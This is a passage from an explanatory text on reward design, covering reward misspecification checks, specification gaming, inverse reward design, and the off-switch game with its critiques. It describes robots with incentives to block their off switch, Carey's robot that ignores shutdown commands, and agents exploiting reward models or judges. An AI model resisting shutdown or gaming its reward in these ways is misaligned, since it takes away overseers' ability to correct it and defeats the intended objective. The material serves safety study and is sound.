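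Platforms can run experiments large enough to investigate whether recommendations change users' tastes. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly split Netflix users into eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, each group saw more of one category, such as films or unscripted shows. That design measures how recommendations affect what people choose. To detect a change in taste, researchers would also have to compare the groups after their recommendations returned to normal.

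Ordinary product tests, which give a new algorithm to a small share of users while everyone else keeps the old one, are less suitable. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that the old algorithm continues to shape user behaviour, what creators make and the training data, so the test can misstate the effect of full deployment. A platform could therefore miss or overestimate a slow effect on its users.

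On this evidence, Russell's argument about incentives is sound for systems that optimise over a long enough period, but his claim that deployed algorithms learn to make people more predictable remains unproven. A direct test would randomly assign people to recommenders with short or long horizons, then show everyone the same neutral selection and compare how predictable each group's choices had become.

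If the effect is real, the remedies for other kinds of tampering are hard to apply to it. Judging future recommendations by a user's present tastes would remove the incentive to change those tastes, but it would also hold users to tastes they would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues suggest keeping changes close to a set of "safe shifts", such as the way preferences would develop without the recommender. Like the inaction baseline for side effects, this requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, which is hard to make for someone who has used recommenders for years.

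## Testing a reward function and repairing it

A platform may need an experiment on millions of people to learn what its objective does to them. Many other faults are much cheaper to find. A designer can catch them before training anything, with a list of outcomes and some arithmetic:

1. List possible outcomes, including failures and doing nothing.
2. Rank them by the intended objective, without looking at the reward function.
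3. Calculate the return of each outcome.
4. Compare the two rankings.

If the reward function and a person rank any two outcomes in opposite orders, the stated objective is misspecified. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest comparing outcomes in pairs because people find it hard to score outcomes consistently but can often say which of two is better.

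### A driving reward

Suppose a self-driving car has 300 seconds to make a 1-kilometre trip. It earns 1 point for every 10 metres of progress, loses 0.1 for every second it stands still, and loses 10 for a collision, which ends the trip.

| Outcome | Progress | Idling | Return if a collision costs 10 | Return if it costs 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits 60 seconds at red lights, arrives | 100 | −6 | 94 | 94 |
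| Stays parked | 0 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Crashes after 500 metres without stopping | 50 | 0 | 40 | −100 |
| Crashes after 900 metres without stopping | 90 | 0 | 80 | −60 |
| Runs the red lights, arrives | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The designer prefers the first outcome and would rather the car stay parked than crash. But with a collision penalty of 10, both crashes score far above parking. The crash at 500 metres scores below parking only if the penalty exceeds 80. A car that crashes just short of the destination has already earned almost 100 points, so the penalty must exceed 130 to cover the whole route. On a 3-kilometre trip with the same time limit, it would have to exceed 330.

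Changing the collision penalty can't correct the last row, because the reward function has no term for traffic lights. In this example, adding a penalty of more than 6 points for running a red light would correct it.

These returns are undiscounted, which is the usual choice for a task that ends. Most learners discount anyway, and that can undo the repair. At 10 metres per second, the halfway crash comes after 50 seconds. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 per tenth of a second, the crash penalty is discounted to 0.7% of its size at the start of the trip, and it would have to exceed about 1,660 for parking to have the higher return.

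The table also treats every outcome as certain, whereas a real car takes risks. Let $q$ be the share of trips that end in the halfway crash, let all others end in the first outcome, and let $C$ be the collision penalty. Driving and parking then score the same when

$$94(1-q) + (50 - C)\,q = -30, \qquad \text{or} \qquad C = \frac{124}{q} - 44.$$

At a penalty of 150, $q$ is 0.64. The reward function now correctly ranks parking above crashing, but it still favours driving even if 63% of trips end in a crash.

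Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison of rankings into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. If a person and a reward function agree on $P$ pairs of outcomes and disagree on $Q$, and neither has ties, the score is

$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q}.$$

The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The designer of the driving reward ranked six pairs of outcomes, placing the first outcome above the other four and parking above each crash. The original reward function ranks three of the six pairs correctly and scores 0. Raising the collision penalty to 150 increases the score to 0.67, and also adding the red-light penalty increases it to 1. A designer can add potential-based shaping to help the agent learn without changing the score, provided the task never ends and the outcomes share the same starting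 conditions.

The score gives a mistake about a crash the same weight as a mistake about a red light. It also depends on the list of outcomes being compared, which should include gambles. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues' paper, success returns 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. These returns put the three outcomes in the right order, but they also rank a policy that crashes on one trip in ten and otherwise succeeds above parking, because its expected return is 4.

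In a small study of 11 practitioners, Muslimani and colleagues found that people who could see the score were 41% more successful at picking reward functions that produced good policies. Participants chose between reward functions instead of writing their own.

### Eight checks on published rewards

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, ten of which they examined closely. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, and failing any of the other four is a warning.

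| Check | What to look for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; none of the 8 examined closely discussed a guarantee |
| Preference order | Outcomes ranked against human consensus | 7 of 9 reward functions put a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and parking score the same | None of the 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
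| Loopholes | Bad learned behaviour that the reward encourages | Nothing catastrophic; one racing car hugged the centre of the track |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes people care about that the reward leaves out | No count; passenger comfort is their example |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same thing | No count; collision and repair costs can overlap |
| Trial and error | Rewards tuned until the agent behaves | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
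| Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, time step or ending condition | 9 of 10 papers |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway with one that stays parked. Under the reward function published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, crashing has a return of 501 and staying parked has a return of 0. The car gains a point per metre, and they report that a total wreck subtracts 0.00002 points. Another paper's reward function gives crashing 601.5 and staying parked −50. Knox and colleagues had to assume some speeds and route lengths, but these gaps are too wide for the assumptions to matter much. One of the seven reward functions that failed the check was for a racing video game, where a crash is less serious.

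The two reward functions that passed this check failed the next one. The stricter of them gives a car that crashes about once per kilometre the same score as a parked car. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of legally drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. Lowering the break-even rate even to that of these drivers, about one crash per 2,000 kilometres, would require a collision penalty of around 248,000 in the example above.

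Stating every term in money, as Knox and colleagues suggest, makes that penalty look less absurd. If a passenger would pay $2 for the 100-point trip, a point is worth 2 cents and the penalty comes to about $5,000, which is modest for a collision. The U.S. Department of Transportation already has a figure for risks to life, having valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

Knox and colleagues accept that an untrained policy facing such a penalty can learn never to move. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper value as the car improves. Any leniency is temporary, and the final objective still reflects how seriously people take crashes.

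### What trial and error does

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward function in an hour. The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

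The obvious reward function gave 1 point for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and every algorithm available to participants could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants added shaping. Of the 30 final reward functions, 25 encoded the task when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

The main cause was that participants rated how good each state seemed without considering how rewards add up over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever. This earns 0.3 on most steps, whereas a trip to the food risks −1 for each step of the walk back on which the agent is both hungry and thirsty. Calculating the returns of two or three complete episodes would have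 exposed the mistake.

Booth and colleagues also tested for *overfitting*, which here means tuning a reward function so closely to one algorithm or its settings that it works badly with others. They selected the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. They then used three standard algorithms to retrain agents on every reward function those participants had tried. For 15 of the 22, a discarded reward function clearly beat the submitted one on at least one algorithm. With the algorithm DDQN, one participant's discarded reward function scored 138,092, while the submitted one scored 1,031.

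The threshold for "clearly" was fairly low, at 20,000 steps without hunger out of a possible million. Some participants may have chosen badly after a few noisy runs, rather than overfitting their reward function to one algorithm. The computer experiments in the same paper are stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' performance on the true task. When they changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost uncorrelated with the old one (0.07). Across four algorithms and 107 reward functions, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The scores covered all of training, so they partly measure how fast the agents learned, and all these results come from one small grid.

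An agent's good behaviour in a trial is weak evidence that its reward function is right. Knox and colleagues would still allow designers to adjust rewards by trial and error in two cases. A designer may tune a shaping reward that is separate from the true reward, and may change the true reward after learning something about what they want from the agent's behaviour.

Language models now do much of this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes reward code, trains a policy on it and revises the code based on the results. Before training a policy on a new reward function, one of these systems, CARD, uses a version of the ranking test to check whether the function scores past successes above past failures. In the paper's tests on humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking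 or crawling, but human raters judged all nine unnatural.

The researchers wrote two bad policies by hand to check whether the learning algorithm was causing the unnatural behaviour. One hopped facing backwards and the other rocked in place. Both scored about as well as the trained policies, so the fault was in the benchmark's reward. Anyone with a simulator can run this test before training by scripting the laziest or strangest behaviour they can think of and checking its score.

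### Watching a training run

During training, the designer should plot true success, the total reward, and each term of the reward separately. If the total rises because one term is rising while true success stays flat, the agent has probably found a loophole. Sudden jumps, even upward ones, are worth investigating because Pan and colleagues saw abrupt changes in larger networks.

Video is useful but misses a lot, including how much force a robot applies. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. People's ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated strongly with the benchmark score for simple manipulation (0.78), but only weakly for assistive care (0.36) and humanoid movement (0.26). Only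 two people did the rating, both co-authors of the paper, but it seems safe to conclude that a designer should log forces and speeds as well as video.

The choice of test scenes also affects which flaws designers find. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a vehicle whose flawed driving reward led it to crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars. A rule that picked scenes by apparent difficulty had rated such roads easy. Searching for scenes that would reveal flaws in the reward worked better than choosing the hardest scenes or choosing at random.

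When bad behaviour appears, Knox and colleagues suggest editing the recorded attempt just enough to remove it, then comparing the returns of the original and edited versions. The car that ran the lights scored 100 and the same trip with stops scores 94, so the reward is at fault. If the edited version had scored higher, the reward would already rank the two correctly, and the designer should look for a problem in the learning algorithm or the training time. After a repair, it makes sense to add the new pair to the list of outcomes and recheck the whole list, because a changed weight can reverse an older comparison.

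### A catalogue as a checklist

By April 2020, the DeepMind catalogue that Krakovna and colleagues describe held about 60 cases of reward hacking. They group the causes, and each group suggests a question about a new reward function. For the driving reward, the questions might be:

- Can the car collect a reward for progress again and again, as the boat in CoastRunners did with its targets?
- What else has to be true for a trip to count as a success? In the brick-stacking task, a full description would have said that the brick must be the right way up and lined up with the one below.
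- If people score the trips, what can't they see?
- What does the simulator get wrong? One simulated robot that should have learned to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.
- Can the car change the measurement or the passenger's wishes? A traffic system could raise its score by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach.

A designer can't use the catalogue to estimate how likely specification gaming is. Krakovna explained in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018) that the list merged earlier collections, invited readers to send in more, and was for clear hacks, not merely poor solutions. It omits mild failures and reward functions that worked, so there is no total from which to calculate a rate. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she calls the evidence for specification gaming strong, citing over 70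 examples. That is a fair description of the evidence that it happens in many kinds of system. To estimate a rate, researchers have to choose the reward functions before they know which ones fail, as Knox and colleagues did when they searched leading conferences and journals. Their result of seven out of nine is a real proportion, though the sample is very small and comes from one field.

### Whether repair is enough

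Testing would matter less if people could safely fix each fault after it caused trouble. In a public online exchange with Russell in 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued roughly that they could. The exchange began with an article in which LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador dismissed fears of an accidental AI takeover.

LeCun accepted that nobody can foresee all the consequences of an objective. He proposed making objectives easy to change and changing them whenever bad effects appear. Societies already do this with laws, which correct the incentives of people and companies, and he thought it should be easier with machines because engineers can edit their objectives directly. He expected mistakes, as with early jetliners that lost their wings, but thought only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards.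 As an example of a routine repair, he cited Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion.

Russell replied that the example supported his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that wasn't especially intelligent but reached billions of people for hours every day. The company reset the objective, but only after the system had been running on it. He added that effects on what people want and believe are hard to measure, so governments can't easily charge a company for them as they can for pollution.

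Russell's other example was the fossil fuel industry, which he described as a maximiser of profit that foresaw global warming five decades ago and campaigned successfully against attempts to limit it. In that case people noticed the harm and still failed to correct the objective. But it was the people running the companies who resisted, so the example doesn't show that a machine would. Russell argues for that separately, with the example of a robot that gains by preventing its own shutdown.

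LeCun's position holds only if harm becomes visible while it is still small, someone traces it to the objective, and that person is able and willing to change the objective. Russell assumes that at least one of these conditions will sometimes fail in a system powerful enough for the failure to be disastrous. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks who took part, suggested that LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but Russell would not. He also worried that as systems become more powerful, their errors do more damage and leave less time to react.

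LeCun's conditions hold for a car in a simulator, where a crash is obvious and does no damage, and the engineer can change the penalty the same afternoon. They hold less well for a recommender that slowly changes its users' tastes. LeCun also argued that essentially no AI system was autonomous, since systems learned in advance and then simply carried out their task. That was reasonable in 2019 but is out of date now that language-model agents act on their own over long tasks.

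Booth and colleagues' study bears on the first condition, noticing the error. Half of the participants said aloud at some point that they had spotted a mistake before they changed their reward function, and all of them could retrain and check the result. Sixteen still submitted a reward function that failed in some layouts. Participants had only an hour, and a product in use for years would reveal more faults, but people can repair only the faults that appear in situations they have seen.

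LeCun and Russell agreed that objectives have to be able to change. LeCun expected that handlers would be able to train part of a future machine's objective through simple interaction, much as people teach children. Russell wanted the machine to be uncertain about its objective from the start, and to leave alone parts of the world whose value to people is unknown to it.

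## Learning the objective from people

Russell's case for making a machine uncertain about its objective starts from the problem that a fixed objective gives it an incentive to resist correction. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 point for every step that ends with a clean floor, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$. If it runs forever, its return is 100. If its owner is going to switch it off after ten steps to rewrite the reward, its return is only about 9.6. But if it can spend two steps blocking the switch and then keep cleaning, its return is about 98. The robot has this incentive even without a survival instinct or a reward for staying on. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point by citing Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

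This incentive affects only machines that can predict a shutdown and do something about it, which most classical controllers can't. For machines that can, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes three remedies. A designer can adjust the reward so that the machine is indifferent to correction. The designer can also build the machine to plan as though it will never be corrected, like the diamond-collecting agent that Everitt and colleagues described. The third remedy, which Russell prefers, is to make the machine uncertain about its objective and let it learn from people.

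Uncertainty about the objective changes a robot's behaviour only if the robot can get more evidence about it. If a robot assigns equal probability to a tidy desk being worth +4 or −2 to its owner, and can never find out which, it will behave exactly like a robot with a fixed reward of +1. Russell's proposal therefore differs from the standard model in that the machine receives information about human preferences while it runs. He counts almost anything people do as evidence, including choices, commands and inaction.

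### What behaviour reveals

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) algorithms observe someone's behaviour and look for a reward function that would explain it. This reverses the usual problem of finding behaviour that maximises a given reward, much as Kalman did for control laws. Andrew Ng and Russell formally introduced the problem in 2000 and recognised that many reward functions explain the same behaviour.

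The same actions can fit several reward functions. Suppose a robot sees its owner vacuum the kitchen every evening. The owner may value a clean floor or may enjoy vacuuming. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because it makes every policy optimal. If the robot only has to vacuum the same kitchen every evening, it doesn't matter whether it is rewarded for the clean floor or for vacuuming. But if the family goes on holiday and the floor stays clean, a robot rewarded for a clean floor would do nothing, while one rewarded for vacuuming would still vacuum. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that combining observations from several environments can reduce this ambiguity.

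An IRL algorithm also needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how people's actions depend on what they want. A common one is that people usually choose the better option but sometimes slip, and slip less often when more is at stake:

$$P(\text{choose } A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)/\beta}}.$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the values of the options, and a larger $\beta$ means more careless choices. If the owner picks the quiet setting over the fast one 88% of the time, the difference in value is $2\beta$. That could be 2 points for a careful person with $\beta = 1$, or 20 points for a careless one with $\beta = 10$. Without knowing $\beta$, the robot can still rank one person's options, but it can't determine which of two people in the household cares more.

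People's systematic mistakes cause more serious errors in the inferred reward than their random ones. In Russell's example, a machine that watches someone lose at chess and assumes that people are perfectly rational may conclude that the loser wanted to lose. Researchers have built models of people who discount the future inconsistently or dislike risk. Skalse and Abate report an empirical study in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them.

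Behaviour alone does not determine both the behavioural model and the reward. Someone who always takes the lift could be perfectly pursuing a reward for taking lifts, or perfectly failing to pursue a reward for taking the stairs. Both explanations fit every observation, though they imply opposite wishes. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that degenerate solutions are always available to an algorithm that learns both parts from the same behaviour, even if it prefers simple explanations. The designer therefore has to supply some assumption about how people go wrong.

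### The written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward function, and it is informative even when it is wrong. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat the reward function as evidence about what the designer wants in the situations the designer had in mind. Their example is a robot that has to reach a target while staying on dirt paths and off the grass. Its designer tests it on land with only dirt and grass, but it later encounters lava.

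They assume that designers tend to pick reward functions that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights in the written reward, $w^*$ the weights the designer really has in mind, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top} \phi(\xi)\,]\big),$$

where $\xi$ is the route a robot takes in $\tilde M$ when it optimises $\tilde w$, and $\phi(\xi)$ records the features of that route, such as how many grass cells it crosses. In this formula a higher $\beta$ means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$. One of their approximations amounts to pretending that the designer gave $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in training, and running IRL on them.

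Since the training environment has no lava, any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so the written reward gives the robot no reason to change its initial beliefs about lava. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step and considers three values for a lava cell equally likely.

| Value of a lava cell | Straight route, 5 steps, one on lava | Detour, 9 steps |
|---|---|---|
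| −10 | −15 | −9 |
| 0 | −5 | −9 |
| +10 | 5 | −9 |
| Average | −5 | −9 |
| Worst case | −15 | −9 |

A robot that maximises its average reward across the plausible reward functions still walks into the lava, because averaging discards the uncertainty about which function is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst reward function in a sample of plausible ones, so it takes the detour around the lava.

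"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grids called Lavaland, where training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass and test maps were 5% lava, and measured how often the robot touched lava. In one version, two sensors gave matching readings for every cell in training, but lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. A robot that took the written reward literally could head for the lava, while the inverse-design robot went to a target for which both readings matched. In two harder versions, the robot had only 50 numbers describing each cell and no lava detector. The method still avoided lava well when the designer's reward was a linear function of those numbers. Every method did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because it could label some of the lava as a target.

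Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key. The robot must also start with something close to the true reward among those it considers possible. The experiments assumed simple linear rewards and a designer whose errors have no systematic bias. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each one, and the robot treats them all as evidence of the same underlying wishes. The paper reports that this made the designer's work easier and improved performance.

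Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, object that a designer may misunderstand the environment. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, but the designer believes the reverse. Any reward that looks right to the designer makes the robot press the wrong switch, so Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that no single true reward exists for inverse reward design to find. The example works only if the reward depends on which switch the robot presses, because a reward for reaching the safe state would suit both the environment the designer imagines and the real one. It is a good argument for rewarding outcomes instead of the steps a designer expects to lead to them. Mechergui and Sreedharan's own method similarly tries to infer which states the designer wants the robot to reach or avoid.

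### The off-switch game

In IRL, the robot only watches the person. In an *assistance game*, first called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), the person and the robot act in the same environment and share a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions. Only the person knows $\theta$, which describes what they want. The robot starts with a probability distribution over $\theta$ and updates it as they interact. Since the person knows that the robot is learning, they may act to teach it, for example by tidying one shelf slowly while it watches.

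The off-switch game is a very small assistance game. Suppose the robot has a plan to rearrange its owner's kitchen. It can carry out the plan at once and bypass the owner, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the plan and wait, and the owner then either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot believes the plan is worth +1 to the owner with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth

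$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-2) = 0.1.$$

An owner who knows the plan's value will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7.$$

The robot leaves the switch alone because doing so better serves its own objective. The owner's decision gives it information about whether the plan is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the owner is rational, waiting for that decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

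Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. Waiting is then worth

$$0.7 \times 0.75 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.25 \times (-2) = 0.375,$$

which is still well above 0.1. Waiting remains the best choice until the owner's error rate passes about 46%. If the switch went off at random, like a lightning strike, waiting would never beat the better of acting and shutting down. The robot's incentive depends on the owner's decision carrying information.

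It also depends on how sure the robot is.

| Robot's belief that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for an owner who never errs | Wait for an owner who errs a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.375 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

A robot that is certain the plan is good gains nothing by consulting even a perfect owner, and loses 0.25 by consulting the fallible one. It stops consulting the fallible owner once it is more than about 86% confident that the plan is good. Acting without consulting a person is sometimes right, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

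A robot needs some information about what its owner wants in order to choose which plan to propose, so a designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

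### When the robot stops deferring

In the game, the robot can learn about the plan only from the owner's decision, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised as an important limitation. Suppose the robot could also find out whether the plan is good by reading the owner's messages. If it blocks the switch, reads them and then decides, it gets 0.7, compared with 0.375 from waiting for the fallible owner. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore limits the result to agents whose uncertainty is well founded and who correctly model the human as the source of their objective.

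Private information causes a similar problem. A robot may know that the baby has gone out with a grandparent, while the owner thinks the baby is asleep and would stop the vacuuming. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that such information gives an AI new incentives to disable its off switch, though it can always defer to a rational, fully informed person. Telling the owner about the baby would solve this case, but according to the paper, simple interventions meant to make an AI defer can backfire.

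A more basic objection concerns errors in the robot's program. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. The person knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, and the robot assigns them equal probability. In one game in ten, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus. The faulty robot then calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person says. When $\theta$ is 1, the person loses 50. This happens in 5% of games, which amounts to an average loss of 2.5 points per game, more than the person can gain from the other 95%.

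Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. The robot is uncertain about $\theta$, as the theory requires, but both values it considers lead to the same wrong conclusion. If the designer instead hard-codes the robot to obey the command, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which earns 0.9 on average. This still fails if the robot can avoid situations in which the command works. Carey also tried compensating the robot for the reward it loses by shutting down. This worked when evading the switch slightly reduced the robot's reward, but failed when evading it slightly increased the reward, for example because the robot could reuse the switch's parts.

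Carey argues that people need an off switch most when every other precaution has failed, and that a robot that defers only if its beliefs are right may not defer then. This is a convincing reason to build a separate switch that depends on as little of the robot's program as possible. It is a weaker objection to making the robot uncertain about its objective, because a robot with a fixed objective and the same sign error would behave at least as badly.

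*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how deference changes as a robot learns. At each step a person gives an order, and the robot either follows it or does what it thinks the person would prefer. With a correct model, a robot that infers preferences does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and does better if the person makes mistakes. But its obedience falls as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are in fact best. In the table above, such a robot would start at 70% and move past 86%. Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*, because the robot stops accepting correction once it has nothing left to learn from it.

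Supporters can reply that if the robot has learned correctly, its disobedience benefits its owner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot which knows exactly what its owner wants may still lack some fact about the world that the owner knows, so the robot can still learn from the owner's decision. People's preferences also change, so the robot has more to learn. All three replies assume that the robot's model is roughly right, but the danger is that the robot becomes confident in a wrong model.

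Milli and colleagues also studied robots with the wrong set of features. Robots whose models left out features that people cared about were less obedient than they should have been, while robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient. A designer should therefore err on the side of including too many features. The paper also shows that a robot using maximum likelihood, a standard statistical estimate, should almost always follow a person's first order. If it is inclined to refuse, its model is probably missing something, and it should fall back on obedience. Carey responds that a check that detects some kinds of error leaves the robot unresponsive to correction when it has another kind.

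### Assistance games at a larger scale

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals in a version of Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. They share a score, which rises by 1 for each correct block either of them places or removes and falls by 1 for each wrong one.

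PPO produced an assistant that did almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and it learned not to build. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from working. Their algorithm trains a network to predict the hidden plan and the person's next action, then uses those predictions to search ahead, as AlphaZero does in chess and Go.

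Training the assistant required a simulated person. Programs that built houses optimally predicted real people's actions poorly. The best simulated person combined planning with imitation of real players, based on only 18 recorded sessions with five people. The table shows results with this simulated person on houses the assistant had not seen in training. The imitation-trained assistant learned from recordings of an expert human helper, much as language models imitate human examples in an early stage of their training.

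| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained by imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The assistance-game assistant also cut the number of actions needed when it worked with real people. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When they broke one or two blocks that the assistant had misplaced, it often removed the other misplaced blocks itself.

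This is progress on the computational problem, which had looked like the main obstacle to using assistance games. It offers little evidence about off switches, because nobody in the game had a reason to shut the assistant down. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare their method with training on human ratings. They judged training on ratings hard to apply in Minecraft, where raters would have to decide whether a single step left or right was useful.

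They also sketch a version for language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions and less reason to mislead the user, because the reward would not depend on the user's opinion. But the judge's score would still be a proxy, and the assistant could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

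### Reward models from comparisons

Developers of language models mostly took a simpler approach and asked people which of two answers is better. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on similar comparisons in 2017, and the method was later applied to text under the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers collect many comparisons and use them to train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores each answer.

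The usual assumption about people's choices is the formula from inverse reinforcement learning, which in this setting is called the Bradley–Terry model. If $y_w$ is the answer a person preferred for prompt $x$ and $y_l$ is the other one, the network's loss on that comparison is

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))}}.$$

The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. If the model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, that probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the two answers equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores the preferred answer 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all comparisons.

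Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 points to the score of every answer to the same prompt changes nothing. The formula also allows for random mistakes by raters, but not for systematic ones. If raters consistently favour long answers because they look thorough, the network learns to give long answers higher scores, just as Russell's chess observer concludes that the loser wanted to lose.

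In the simplest version of the method, the developer then freezes the reward model and trains the language model to score highly on it. This gives the language model no incentive to find out where the reward model is wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues add that rewarding each answer separately discourages a model from asking what the user meant.

### Optimising a reward model too far

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, measured what happens when a policy optimises a frozen reward model for too long. Human raters would have been expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

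The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For *best-of-n* sampling, where the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

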